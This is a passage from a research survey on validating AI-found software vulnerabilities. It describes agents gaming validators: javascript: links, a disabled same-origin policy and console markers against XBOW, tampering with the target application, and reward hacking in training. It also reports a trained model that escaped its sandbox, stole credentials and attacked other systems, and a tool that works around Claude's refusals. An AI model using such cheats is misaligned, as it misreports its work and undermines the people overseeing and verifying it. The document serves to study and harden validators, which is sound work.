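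These attacks are errors in a benchmark because an agent that gets in through an easy flaw has not shown that it can exploit the hard one. A comparison between two agents also means little if they attacked different flaws. GPT-5.5 is 7% behind Claude Mythos Preview when all flags are counted, but 24% behind when only intended exploits are counted.

An attack through a different flaw from the one reported would mislead a defender who wants to know whether the reported flaw is dangerous enough to patch tonight. It is still useful to a defender who wants to know whether attackers can get in, because it shows that they can and that patching the reported flaw won't stop them. The sensible response is to keep the exploit and correct the report. Some of these other flaws may not be new discoveries, since the targets are old versions of software and the agents may already know about other flaws in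 them.

Agents make similar substitutions when they only review warnings. *Sifting the Noise* (2026), which compared agents that filter out false alarms, found that the agents often confirmed a different security issue from the one under test.

An agent can also capture a flag without an exploit. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,435 attempts by six models at 240 capture-the-flag challenges from four benchmarks. Depending on the benchmark, only 62% to 87% of the captured flags could be traced to an exploit in the record of the attempt. In other cases, for example, the agent read a flag that the challenge left exposed or remembered one from training.

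A missing exploit doesn't always mean the agent took a shortcut. In 127 cases, the flag first appeared in the model's reasoning rather than in the target's output. Human reviewers judged that the model had worked out the answer in 115 of these cases and recalled it in nine.

To tell more easily whether a flag had an exploit behind it, Milner and colleagues tried a keyword search on the command that first revealed the flag. The search was useless because it marked 28% of the flags with an exploit behind them as suspicious and 29% of those without one. The same command can be part of an honest analysis or can reveal the flag by luck, depending on what came before it.

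### Adding a judge to a mechanical check

Simple rules cannot determine which flaw an attack used, so a judge has to read the record. ExploitGym mainly uses two agents as judges, one running GPT-5.5 and the other Claude Opus 4.6. Each receives the full record of the attempt, the exploit files, the original input and the description of the flaw.

To test the judges, two of the researchers independently labelled 59 attempts that had captured a flag. They settled their disagreements and dropped one attempt that neither could classify. The intended flaw was used in 30 of the remaining 58 attempts and not in the other 28. The GPT-5.5 judge matched the human labels on all 58, and the Claude judge matched them on 56. In both of its errors, the Claude judge accepted an attack on an unrelated bug as an attack on the intended flaw.

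These results are very good, but only 28 of the attempts should have failed, so even a judge with a perfect score could have a false-accept rate of up to about 10%. In the main experiment, the two judges agreed on 294 of 313 attempts, and people decided the other 19. The runs with Claude Mythos Preview had only the Claude judge. If that judge wrongly accepts two in 28 attempts that should fail, about five of the model's 157 successes used another flaw, which would barely change its result.

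Model judges can do much worse when no mechanical check comes first. *Generating Proof-of-Vulnerability Tests to Help Enhance the Security of Complex Software* (Kanchi, Zang and colleagues, 2026) describes PoVSmith, which writes tests to show that a flaw in a library exposes an application that uses it. PoVSmith produced 152 tests, and people judged that 84 of them demonstrated the attack. GPT-5.1 read each test and its log and judged 103 of the 152 correctly, or 68%. It accepted 69 of the 84 good tests but also 34 of the 68 bad ones, and it always reported high confidence. The coding agent that had written the tests judged 62% of them correctly.

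One of the bad tests passed malicious text to an application that uses Fastjson, a library for reading data. It then compared Fastjson's version number with 1.2.83, the first safe release, and raised an error with the message "Vulnerable fastjson version detected". The message was true, but the test had not shown that an attacker could exploit the application. In 37 other cases the application did not behave as if vulnerable, possibly because its developers had added their own protection or used the library in a way that nobody could exploit. The agent missed this and wrote a test anyway.

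ExploitGym's judges were newer models with more material to read, which probably explains part of the gap. Their task was also easier, because the flag had already established that an attack worked and they only had to identify which flaw it used. PoVSmith's judge had to determine whether the attack had worked at all, using logs in which success sometimes appears as a passing test and sometimes as a failing one.

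This suggests using a judge after a mechanical check, and only for the question that the check leaves open. In that position the judge can only remove accepted findings, so it never raises the false-accept rate *f*. Suppose one candidate in 100 is real and the mechanical check has r = 99% and f = 1%, which gives a precision of 50%. Adding a judge with GPT-5.1's error rates would raise precision to 62% and lose 18% of the real findings. A judge with the Claude judge's error rates from the audit would raise precision to 93%. Both precision figures optimistically assume that the judge does no worse than usual on the false findings that passed the mechanical check.

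A judge that can overrule a rejection is much riskier, because it can accept findings for which no test worked. It may also mistake effort for success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), a study of agents that wrongly report finishing everyday tasks such as retail returns, found that model judges treated longer and more complex sequences of actions as evidence of success. ExploitGym's judges also read long records, but only from agents that had captured a flag.

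### Real demonstrations that maintainers reject

A proof can trigger exactly the flaw the agent claimed and still fail to persuade the maintainers, often because the setting is unrealistic. ExploitGym's main experiment, for example, switched off standard defences such as loading a program at unpredictable memory addresses. When the researchers repeated the successful tasks with the defences on, Claude Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21.

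The result of running a proof can depend on the setting, as it did for one flaw in V8. The original input crashed only a debug build, which has extra internal checks for developers. On the normal build it caused a harmless error, so a maintainer who tried it there might have closed the report. GPT-5.4 found a variation that made the normal build read memory it shouldn't, and developed this into an attack that ran code. But the attack worked only because the benchmark had switched off V8's sandbox and address randomisation, and it failed when those defences were on.

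Maintainers might reject such a finding because the attack does not threaten a normal installation by itself, but the flaw is real, and a better attacker might get around the defences. Mozilla avoids this decision for most memory errors in Firefox because it does not require an exploit for them, while AnyPoC's checker rejects proofs that need an unrealistic set-up.

Maintainers also reject demonstrations of intended behaviour. Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (May 2026) describes a report of five vulnerabilities that Claude Mythos had identified in curl. After several hours of work, the security team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability and classed another as an ordinary bug. The other three were false positives because they concerned shortcomings that curl's documentation already describes. A running proof could not have made those three valid, because the dispute was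 over whether curl is meant to behave differently.

The third common reason is that the proof needs privileges an attacker would not have. An administrator can already shut a machine down, so finding a new way to crash it usually gains them nothing. The crash is still real and will recur each time the proof is replayed. Running the proof from an ordinary account, as DeepBinary does, catches many of these cases, but somebody still has to decide what an ordinary account should be able to do.

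In 2026, the Linux kernel's developers spelled out which bugs count as security bugs, partly because of AI. In *Documentation*, a patch to the project's guidance, Tarreau (2026) explained that automated tools had increased the number of security reports, most of which should have been ordinary bug reports. Earlier, in April, Greg KH (2026) had responded to a draft rule about privileges in *Documentation*, a mailing-list thread on the same change. Under that draft, an issue is not a security bug if the reporter must "first undermine the system they are attacking" to trigger it.

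Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel's development, later accepted the new guidance, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Merges New Linux Kernel Security Bug Guidelines*. The Linux kernel documentation's *security bugs* page now attributes most of the mislabelled reports to people who don't know the threat model. In *docs*, Corbet added a link to the threat model from the advice on AI-generated reports. According to that advice, many of these reports "go to great lengths inventing theoretical consequences".

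Even with a written threat model, people can still disagree about what counts as a security bug. *The Linux Kernel threat model*, part of the kernel's documentation, states that the kernel lets local users get a fair share of the machine's resources. In June, Askar Safin objected on the mailing list that, if this is read literally, any unfairness in the scheduler, which divides up processor time, would be a security bug. Greg KH replied, "Within reason of course, please use your best judgement."

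## How do agents game validators, and what makes validators harder to game?

Many of PoC-Gym's bad proofs passed because the oracle looked for a marker that any program can print. A model's badly written script can pass such a weak test by accident, but an agent that keeps working until something passes will sooner or later try whatever the test allows. *Gaming a validator* means passing the oracle's test without producing what the test is meant to confirm. It is a form of *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not intend.

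An agent can game a validator without any wish to deceive. If it is told to return an accepted finding, and the program it is searching has no flaw it can find, it can complete the task only through a mistake in the validator.

Repeated attempts make even small mistakes matter. The formula for repeated runs of a race also gives the chance that a validator accepts at least one of *n* independent false proofs, if it accepts each with probability *f*:

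1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| Chance of accepting one false proof (f) | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

XBOW attacked each application 100 times per group of flaws. At that rate, a validator with an *f* of 0.1% would produce a false finding in about one application in ten for each group.

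The formula makes validators look more reliable than they are because it treats attempts as independent, whereas a real agent reads each rejection and changes its next attempt. If the oracle has a flaw, every proof that exploits it passes, so the risk depends on how long the agent takes to find it.

A wrong guess at a canary tells the agent almost nothing, because it rules out only one of an enormous number of possible values. But a canary is secure only if the agent cannot work out its value another way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents could derive the correct flags for *ExploitGym* from the benchmark's published code. A newer exploit benchmark, *CyberBinGym* (2026), puts a fresh secret in each copy of the target, restricts the agent's access to the outside world, and checks how the agent obtained the secret.

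### Three cheats against XBOW's browser check

Dolan-Gavitt calls canaries "fairly robust" to cheating, but checks that work without the target's help are harder to secure. Agents found three ways to beat XBOW's validator for cross-site scripting (XSS), which opens a link from the agent in a browser and waits for a message to appear.

One cheat used a link that began with `javascript:` instead of the usual `https:`. Browsers run the rest of such a link as code. XBOW had forgotten to check how links began, so an agent could submit one that contained its own pop-up command. The pop-up appeared even though the target's website had not produced it. The fix is to accept only ordinary web links.

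Another cheat worked because XBOW had switched off the same-origin policy in the validator's browser. This policy stops code from one website from interfering with pages from another. Without it, the model could "rewrite history", which presumably means it changed the browser's record of the current address so that a pop-up from elsewhere seemed to come from the target. A validator's browser should have the same protections as a victim's browser.

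The last one took advantage of predictable evidence. XBOW accepted the message "666" in the browser's console, a developer log, as a sign that the attack had run. But text can reach the console without any attack, for instance when a page logs whatever a visitor typed. A random message would not fix this, because the page would log that too, so the validator needs a signal that only running code can produce.

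In all three cases the browser showed the expected message. The mistake was to assume that only a flaw in the target could cause the message.

### Taking away the means to cheat

Agents can game a browser check much more thoroughly when they also control the application. In *RECEIPT*, Lyu, Shieh and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 the source code of web applications, a shell on the machine running them, and the passwords to all the test accounts. This access helps an agent find real flaws, but it also made three kinds of gaming possible.

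The agent could use the shell to write its attack directly into the application's database, or edit the source code to add the flaw it then reported. It could also bypass the application by running the script directly in the validator's browser tab. Or it could run the attack from the wrong account. Some applications deliberately let administrators add scripts to pages, so an administrator who does this has not attacked anyone. An attack that affects only the attacker's own browser doesn't count either.

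RECEIPT, the validator that Lyu and colleagues built in response, blocks each of these routes. It restores a clean copy of the application before every replay, which removes anything the agent planted there. The attacker's half of the proof can contain any code, but it runs on a separate machine that can only send web requests. The victim's half is limited to ordinary actions such as clicking, scrolling and filling in a form. The validator logs in the victim itself, and it sets new passwords that the agent has never seen for all accounts with more privileges than the attacker's.

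To detect the attack, RECEIPT adds a function to the victim's browser. It accepts the finding only if code in the page calls that function with a secret created for that replay. A page that only displays or logs the secret does not pass.

Lyu and colleagues added these measures one at a time on 27 applications:

| Validator | Findings accepted | Real findings | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent judges its own work | 11 | 5 | 45% |
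| A script must run in a real browser | 111 | 10 | 9% |
| Also, each replay starts from a clean copy | 67 | 13 | 19% |
| Also, limits on what the attacker's and victim's halves can do | 32 | 14 | 44% |
| Also, fixed accounts for attacker and victim | 14 | 14 | 100% |

Adding a mechanical browser check made precision much worse at first. When the agent judged its own work, it often mistook weak evidence for success and stopped early. The browser check rejected that evidence, so the agent kept working and found five more real flaws, but also reported 95 more false ones. Even with a clean copy of the target, about four in five accepted findings were still false.

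The full version lost none of the real findings. The number of real findings rose from 10 to 14, perhaps because an agent that cannot pass by cheating keeps looking for flaws, but the increase could be chance.

On a larger set of 50 applications, RECEIPT accepted 30 findings, and manual review confirmed that all 30 were real. However, a validator with a true precision of about 90% could also produce 30 correct findings in a row. RECEIPT also depends on people assigning the accounts correctly. If the "attacker" is a user who is allowed to write scripts in the application, the validator will accept harmless behaviour as an attack.

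RECEIPT shows that a validator can handle XSS, which Antiproof leaves out, if it controls how the attacker's code gets into the victim's browser.

### Repairs to exploit validators

Anthropic had to repair its validator several times while testing whether Claude could exploit flaws in Firefox. *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude found "increasingly clever ways to cheat" that did not technically count as exploits. The paper does not describe the individual cheats, but the final rules suggest what the validator had to rule out.

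The target was Firefox's JavaScript engine, run as a standalone program. Code running inside it is not supposed to have access to files. To pass, Claude's exploit had to read a secret file at one predetermined location and write its contents to another, so printing a success message would not have helped. The validator ran the exploit on its own system in a freshly downloaded copy of the engine, so Claude could not tamper with the engine beforehand.

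Anthropic ran the test about 350 times, with varied hints about where to look. If each run had a 0.1% chance of falsely passing the validator, the chance of at least one false success would be 30%; at 1% per run, it would be 97%. Claude Opus 4.6 passed for only two of the dozens of bugs it tried, and the researchers analyzed one exploit by hand to confirm that it worked as claimed. With so few successes, checking each one by hand takes little work compared with running the experiment, and it catches mistakes that nobody thought to program the validator to detect.

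Partial credit creates another opening. *CyberChainBench* (2026) scores agents on attacking and repairing smart contracts. An early version awarded 0.3 points for an exploit that merely compiled, so agents collected the points with empty contracts. The benchmark now scores an exploit by the money it extracts:

score = min(observed profit / reference profit, 1)

Agents also gamed the score for repairs by making the vulnerable function refuse every request, which blocked legitimate transactions along with the attack. The revised test also replays all the contract's past legitimate transactions and requires them to succeed.

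### Gaming within a single run

An agent may find a cheat in one run and start the next run without it, because the model has not changed. How often this happens depends on the task and what the agent has already tried.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models cheat in text games with planted shortcuts, such as a hidden file containing the answer. A program recorded each use of a shortcut, so nobody had to judge the model's intentions. The 12 models tested cheated at least once in 17% of attempts on average, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

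Models generally cheated more as the games became harder. Explicitly forbidding cheating reduced it but did not stop it. In a series of ten word games with a shared memory, models often played several games before they found the shortcut. Once they used it, they nearly always used it again.

These were games, not security tasks, but the effect of difficulty is a bad sign for validators because a search of well-tested software is about as hard as a task can be, since there may be no flaw to find. An agent that discovers a hole in the validator partway through a long search may also fill the rest of its output with false findings. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had added a capture-the-flag task with no permitted solution to its tests of new models, to see how they respond.

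Starting each candidate in a fresh session, without notes from earlier sessions, should limit the damage. But it would also discard useful notes on how to build and test the target, like those that helped AnyPoC write more valid proofs.

### Gaming learned in training

Validators can also supply the score in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts many tasks and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes such training on real bugs from OSS-Fuzz. The agent must produce an input that triggers a particular bug, and earns a reward only if the sanitizer reports the right type of error in the right place. The training uses a fixed rule to check this instead of language model judges, because the judges gave different verdicts on the same proof.

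A false accept does more harm in training than in a search for flaws. In a search it wastes a reviewer's time, but in training it rewards the agent for cheating, so the agent is more likely to use the same cheat on later tasks, where it may be rewarded again.

Several experiments in 2026 show models gaming the programs that grade their answers, which researchers usually call *verifiers*. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) trained a language model against a verifier with known, uncorrected faults. The model's reward rose while its answers became less correct. Independently checking some of the answers and using the results to correct the training reversed the trend.

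A better verifier reduces gaming but may not end it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two language models as graders of medical and science answers. The weaker grader agreed with a reference panel 76–82% of the time, and the stronger one 92%. Under the weaker grader, the trained model's reward rose sharply, while the panel's scores for its answers improved much less and then levelled off. The gap was smaller under the stronger grader, but throughout training that grader still gave credit that the panel would have refused.

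The type of error a validator makes matters, as well as how often it makes one. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes training runs with seven verifiers, each deliberately broken at a single stage, which led to four distinct patterns of behaviour. In *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), cheats that worked on more tasks spread more during training. This effect disappeared when each task had its own copy of the model, so it seems to come from the model applying what it learned on one task to others. This is a concern for exploit validators because a single oracle may check thousands of findings, and a flaw in it can be exploited on all of them.

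Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment that tested whether the habit of gaming validators spreads to unrelated tasks. The company deliberately trained a model, about the size of its Opus models, on 80 of its own training tasks known to be open to gaming. Models had already gamed some of these tasks during real training runs, and reviewers had found the flaws in the others.

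Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) then tested the model in simulated security exercises (*Training a misaligned reward seeker*). It broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward. The version from before this training never made an unauthorised attack. The trained model behaved normally in tests with no obvious grader to satisfy, which makes the problem hard to notice in ordinary use.

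This is good evidence that gaming learned on some tasks can spread to others, at least when training rewards it heavily. But the model's training was much worse than a normal run. Anthropic put several of its public models through the same simulations, and none behaved as badly.

Models also learn to game validators during normal training, though in a milder form. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after the model began to address notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had never mentioned one. The model had also learned to pile up disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. A later review flagged more than 10% of the company's training tasks for faults such as being broken or gameable. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about a task as false alarms. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during one of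 its training runs.

None of these experiments reports how often a model learned to game an exploit validator. The mechanism should be the same for exploit validators, but the size of the effect is unknown.

### The hacker–fixer loop

Most of the repairs described so far were made after a person noticed that an agent had cheated. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) automated the search for flaws so that developers can fix them before agents exploit them.

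The study began with an audit of 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks in which agents do computing jobs by typing commands. Three leading models tried to pass each task without doing it, and without seeing the verifier's code. They succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16%. In one task, the agent had to set up a virtual display that supports three screen sizes. One way to cheat was to replace the program that reports the screen sizes with a script that printed the three expected lines. Other cheats used fake software packages or a fake display process, so blocking any one of these methods would have left the other two available.

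The loop uses three language model agents:

1. The *hacker* tries to pass the verifier without doing the task. It gets up to three attempts per round and can read the verifier's code.
2. The *fixer* studies a successful cheat and changes the verifier to block it.
3. The *solver* attempts the task honestly. If it fails, the loop undoes the change and tells the fixer what went wrong.

The next round starts from the repaired verifier, so the hacker has to find a new exploit. The loop ends when the hacker fails or the rounds run out. Tasks that share grading code also share repairs.

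Reading the verifier's code helped the hacker a great deal. On KernelBench, models write programs for graphics processors, and the verifier compares their speed with that of a reference program. One hacker slowed down the reference program instead of speeding up its own, and achieved a reported speed-up of 93,862 times. Agents that could not see the code did not find this trick in any of 49 attempts.

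Zhong and colleagues ran the loop with a fairly weak model, Gemini 3 Flash, and then had stronger models attack the results without seeing the verifier:

| Benchmark and attacker | Attacks that passed before | Attacks that passed after |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench, Claude Opus 4.7 | 61% | 0% |
| Terminal Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 17% |

The researchers tested only one KernelBench task because all the tasks share the same verifier. They collected one set of attacks and ran it against each version of the verifier, so no attacker could respond to the new defences. With 49 attacks per model, zero successes is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 6%.

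Terminal Bench is a harder test because its 77 tasks have little in common. When the researchers gave the attacker published cheats, its success rate fell only from 50% to 39%. Without those cheats, the attacker still passed 30% of the tasks at least once in three attempts. If every attempt had the same 17% chance of success, that figure would have been 42%. Successes evidently clustered on tasks whose verifiers still had holes, as we would expect if agents keep using a hole once they find it.

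### Weaker models against stronger ones

A follow-up study published in October 2026 used newer models and changed the order of work. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, first moved each verifier to a separate machine and copied over only the files that the agent was supposed to produce. A loop like the earlier one then looked for the remaining holes, and could also change which files the verifier received. (The study also revises the original audit, and counts 409 gameable tasks out of 1,860, or 22%.)

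GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model, did the hardening on 102 Terminal Bench tasks. These are the results when Claude Opus 5 tried to game them:

| Version of the verifiers | Honest attempts that passed | Attacks that passed, without hints | Attacks that passed, with published cheats as hints | Attacks that passed, with the verifier's code visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93% | 70% | 95% | 99% |
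| On a separate machine | 94% | 30% | 18% | 96% |
| Separate machine and 15 rounds of repair | 91% | 12% | 5% | 63% |
| The same, without checks on the repairs | 71% | 8% | 5% | 58% |

Separation accounted for most of the drop in successful attacks by attackers who could not see the code, and it did not require anyone to predict specific cheats. This supports replay on a machine that the agent does not control. Fifteen rounds of repair then cut the remaining success rates by more than half, except for an attacker that could read the verifier, which still passed 63% of the time. On KernelBench, where the success rate of attacks without hints had fallen to zero, Claude Opus 5 still passed in 81% of attempts when it could see the code.

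Much of the protection therefore came from the attacker's ignorance, which may not last. Agents can read published benchmarks and learn about a hidden verifier from its rejections. A canary is safer in this respect because the checking code can be public as long as its value stays secret.

Repeated rounds of attack and repair expose holes that a single large repair misses. In one task, the agent had to fix a bug in Astropy, a Python library for astronomy. The hacker first replaced the real tests with its own. After the fixer blocked this, the hacker disabled a function that the tests used to compare results. Later attacks invented answers for the test cases, skipped tests or ended the program early. The verifier repaired over all these rounds resisted three out of three attacks by Claude Opus 5. Another version, which the fixer repaired once after seeing a batch of attacks, failed against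 all three.

### Repairs that reject honest work

The easiest way to block a cheat is to reject more submissions, including good ones. Without checks on the repairs (last row of the table), cheating fell slightly further, but honest success fell from 91% to 71%.

The KernelBench loop of Zhong and colleagues went wrong in the same way. To save effort, they tested repairs against one fixed reference solution instead of a solver. The fixer blocked the standard way of loading custom code, and the test missed this because the reference solution did not load code that way. The final verifier stopped every attack but also rejected every honest submission. After they ran the fixer again to relax two of its defences, 92–98% of honest attempts passed and the attacks still failed.

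On Terminal Bench, the pass rate for honest attempts fell from 76% to 65% even though a solver checked each repair. In one task, the agent had to debug a statistical program, and the fixer added a test that compared the program's calculations with a reference. The test blocked a cheat that faked a success signal, but it also rejected correct solutions that used a slightly different method.

Zeng and colleagues avoided most of these losses with three checks. A reviewing model rejects repairs that change the task, known honest solutions must still pass, and a solver must complete the task from scratch. In one case, all 11 known solutions passed after a repair, but the repair blocked a file that a new, legitimate solution needed, and only the from-scratch attempt revealed the mistake.

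Asking a model whether a repair works is much less reliable than running it. Rajan (2026) found in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* that 62% of the tests a model wrote to block bad code fixes also failed on the correct fix. A model judge then reported that some of the tests blocked the bad fixes they targeted. Running those tests showed that the judge was wrong in 30 of the 61 cases that a run could settle.

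Neither hardening study worked on validators for security findings, but a security team could use the same method. The hacker would try to get a finding accepted without using a flaw in the target, and after each repair the validator would still have to accept a collection of exploits known to work. That collection should include some unusual exploits, because a repaired validator could wrongly reject kinds of honest proof that nobody tested.

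### Why surviving attacks does not prove soundness

A failed attack on a validator rules out only that attack, just as a failed exploit does not show that a program is safe. A hardened validator has withstood only the attacks that one group of models generated within a limited budget.

A stronger attacker may find other ways to game a validator. On each of 49 coding tasks, Rajan used two models to search for fixes that passed the tests but behaved differently from the correct fix. Claude Sonnet 4 found such fixes for 22% of the tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them for 58% with the same tests. Anyone who claims that a validator resists gaming should therefore state which attacker was used, how many attempts it made and whether it could see the code. Teams also need to repeat the attacks when they adopt a new model.

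Changing the verifier cannot prevent every exploit. One Terminal Bench task requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the data. Inside the container where the test runs, a file destroyed this way looks the same as one that the agent only deleted. Zhong and colleagues conclude that such tasks need a test environment in which the verifier can read the underlying disk.

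## What true findings does the requirement lose, and what does it cost?

A validator that resists gaming can still reject real flaws. AnyPoC rejected about a third of the true reports in its test, and 97% of Antiproof's candidates never led to an accepted exploit, though some of them were probably real. Some kinds of flaw are much harder to prove than others, so a team that requires proof will keep missing the same kinds.

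### Why a real flaw may come without a proof

Finding a flaw is often easier than exploiting it. In a November 2026 survey of language models in vulnerability research, Lbath, Suri and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview completed an exploit in 14% of attempts on a benchmark of browser-engine flaws, and GLM-5.3 in 12%. A validator that required a complete exploit would therefore have rejected about six in seven attempts on real flaws.

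Sometimes the validator cannot recreate the conditions a flaw needs, such as special hardware or an unusual setting. CVE-2026-43760, a flaw in the Screen Sharing feature of Apple's macOS, let attackers create files with root privileges, the highest on the machine. But it worked only if the owner had enabled an old type of password login (Ticong, 2026, *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings*). A validator that leaves this setting off would reject a true report of the flaw.

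Other flaws matter only in combination. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks both noted that Claude Mythos Preview could chain low-severity bugs into a high-severity exploit, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*. A validator that tests each bug separately may reject them all.

The oracle may also test for the wrong effect. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of flaws that its Claude models have found in open-source software. Roughly a quarter of the 95 CVEs listed there in November would neither crash a program nor make it hang. One let an attacker forge certificates that the cryptography library wolfSSL would accept, so a fake website could pass for a bank's. A sanitizer would not detect this flaw, and none of Antiproof's six oracles tests for it.

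Some models refuse to write the attack, and a refusal is not evidence for or against the flaw being real. The security researcher Gadi Evron built a tool to handle Claude's refusals during authorised research, according to tl;dr sec's *Harnessing Harnesses, Generate Decoy Environments, Bug Bounty Singularity*. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme that exempts security professionals from some safeguards.

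### Discarding unproved findings or ranking them lower

Anthropic's bounty policy on HackerOne requires a working proof of concept from everyone, and Anthropic reserves the right to close theoretical reports written by AI as "Not Applicable". Apple instead sorts some reports by evidence. In October 2025 it announced Target Flags, a capture-the-flag system for its bounty. Software can validate a report that includes a captured flag, and Apple can then approve the reward before a patch ships. Other reports wait for a person to check them, as 9to5Mac's *Security Bite* (2026) explains.

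Discarding unproved findings saves the most time and gives reporters a strong reason to test their claims. But if the programme accepts only crashes as proof, it also discards real flaws like the wolfSSL one along with the invented ones. Ranking keeps unproved findings on file, so a team can try them again when a better model or a new oracle arrives. But if proved findings take up all the team's time, nobody reads the rest, and reporters who could have had a quick rejection get no answer.

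There is little data to settle the choice. *SoK* lists two bounty programmes that adopted a proof requirement, with no measured effect.

### When an unproved finding deserves review

A simple rule helps to decide which unproved findings a person should read. Review is worthwhile when

p·V > c

where *p* is the chance that the finding is real, *V* is the value of fixing the flaw and *c* is the cost of the review.

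If 5% of unproved findings are real and each finding takes two hours to review, a reviewer spends 40 hours reading 20 findings for every real flaw. Contrast Security's estimate for scanner findings works out at about $72 an hour, so finding each real flaw costs roughly $2,900 in review time. Fixing a login bypass in a widely used product is worth far more than that, but fixing a crash in an internal tool may not be.

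A failed attempt at proof should lower *p*, by an amount that depends on the validator. If the validator accepts a share *r* of real findings and *f* of false ones, the chance that a rejected finding is real is

p′ = p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f))

The Codex version of AnyPoC accepted about two-thirds of true reports and 4% of false ones. At those rates, a rejection lowers *p* from 5% to 1.8%, and the review time per real flaw rises from 40 hours to about 110. But if the validator has no oracle for this kind of flaw, *r* and *f* are both zero and *p* stays at 5%. Teams should therefore record why a proof is missing, because a finding that failed a suitable test deserves less attention than one that nobody could test.

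In practice *p* and *V* are guesses. Anthropic's scanning product, Claude Security, gives each finding confidence and severity ratings, according to SecurityWeek. A team could use these as rough substitutes. Reviewing a random sample of rejected findings is a safer way to estimate *p*. It would also measure how many real flaws the validator wrongly rejects, which few systems report outside benchmarks.

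### Review by a model that runs nothing

A language model can review unproved findings far more cheaply than a person can, without running the target. *Sifting the Noise* tested this on warnings from static analysis tools, which examine source code without executing it. The researchers gave each warning to Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 or DeepSeek Chat and asked whether it was real. Each model worked either alone or inside one of three agent frameworks, which gave it tools and access to the code. The researchers disabled web browsing where they could, to keep agents from looking up the answers. The agents worked almost entirely by reading. In a few cases, an agent tried to compile a small test program, but the machine had no Java compiler.

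The main test used the OWASP Benchmark, a set of 2,740 small Java programs, about half of them vulnerable. At least one scanner raised a false alarm on 98.3% of the safe programs. Claude Sonnet 4, running in the SWE-agent framework, reduced that to 6.3% but also dismissed 22% of the real flaws.

The researchers then tried warnings from real projects. The last two columns below apply each result to a queue in which 5% of findings are real and a person spends two hours on each finding the model keeps.

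| Warnings and model | False alarms dismissed | Real flaws dismissed | Kept findings that are real | Human hours per real flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4 | 94% | 22% | 39% | 5 |
| Java projects, GPT-5 | 93% | 67% | 21% | 10 |
| Java projects, Claude Sonnet 4 | 68% | 11% | 13% | 16 |
| C and C++ projects, Claude Sonnet 4 | 95% | 4% | 53% | 4 |

(The first and last rows used SWE-agent, and the Java rows used a framework called OpenHands.)

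Model review would cut the 40 hours to between 4 and 16. It cost less than $0.19 per warning on average, under a tenth of AnyPoC's cost per report. The share of real flaws it wrongly rejects varies a great deal, though. In the Java projects, GPT-5 rejected nearly all the false alarms but also 12 of 18 real flaws. These rates are rough because the samples from real projects had only about 50 warnings each. All three models date from 2025.

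Letting the agent explore other files helped most. On the C and C++ warnings, accuracy fell from 96% to 44% when the agent could not open them. A model given the same files all at once, with no chance to explore, reached only 70% accuracy.

The losses were also concentrated in certain types of flaw. On the OWASP Benchmark, Claude missed at most about 2% of flaws for most kinds of injection, but 77% of weak encryption flaws and 85% of weak hashing flaws. Claude may have dismissed the encryption and hashing flaws as mere lapses in good practice. Crashes and canaries rarely reveal such flaws either, so a team that uses model review to recover findings without a proof will still lose many of them.

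Thacker and JD's bug-bounty agent used model review too, with a bot that tried to disprove each finding, and this cut false positives from 80% of reports to 60%. That halves the number of reports someone has to read per real flaw, from five to two and a half. If the bot removed no real findings, it removed about 63% of the false ones, close to Claude's 68% on the Java projects. The agent found 126 vulnerabilities, and 89% of them were either accepted by bounty programmes or closed as duplicates, according to tl;dr sec. The two researchers presumably removed most of the remaining false positives themselves.

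### Apple's cap on open reports

A programme can also limit how many reports it receives, whatever evidence they contain. In June 2026 Apple capped the number of vulnerability reports a researcher can have open. Anyone who reaches the cap must wait 30 days before filing again.

Bynario, a seven-person security company in Milan, reported eight exploits to Apple in 2025. In 2026 it used ChatGPT to find more than 50 potential flaws in macOS within three weeks, according to TechSpot's *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports* (2026). The company tried to report five of them, but the report quota initially blocked it. One of the five was the Screen Sharing flaw, CVE-2026-43760. *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw* (Leong, 2026) puts that flaw's black-market value at $100,000 to $200,000.

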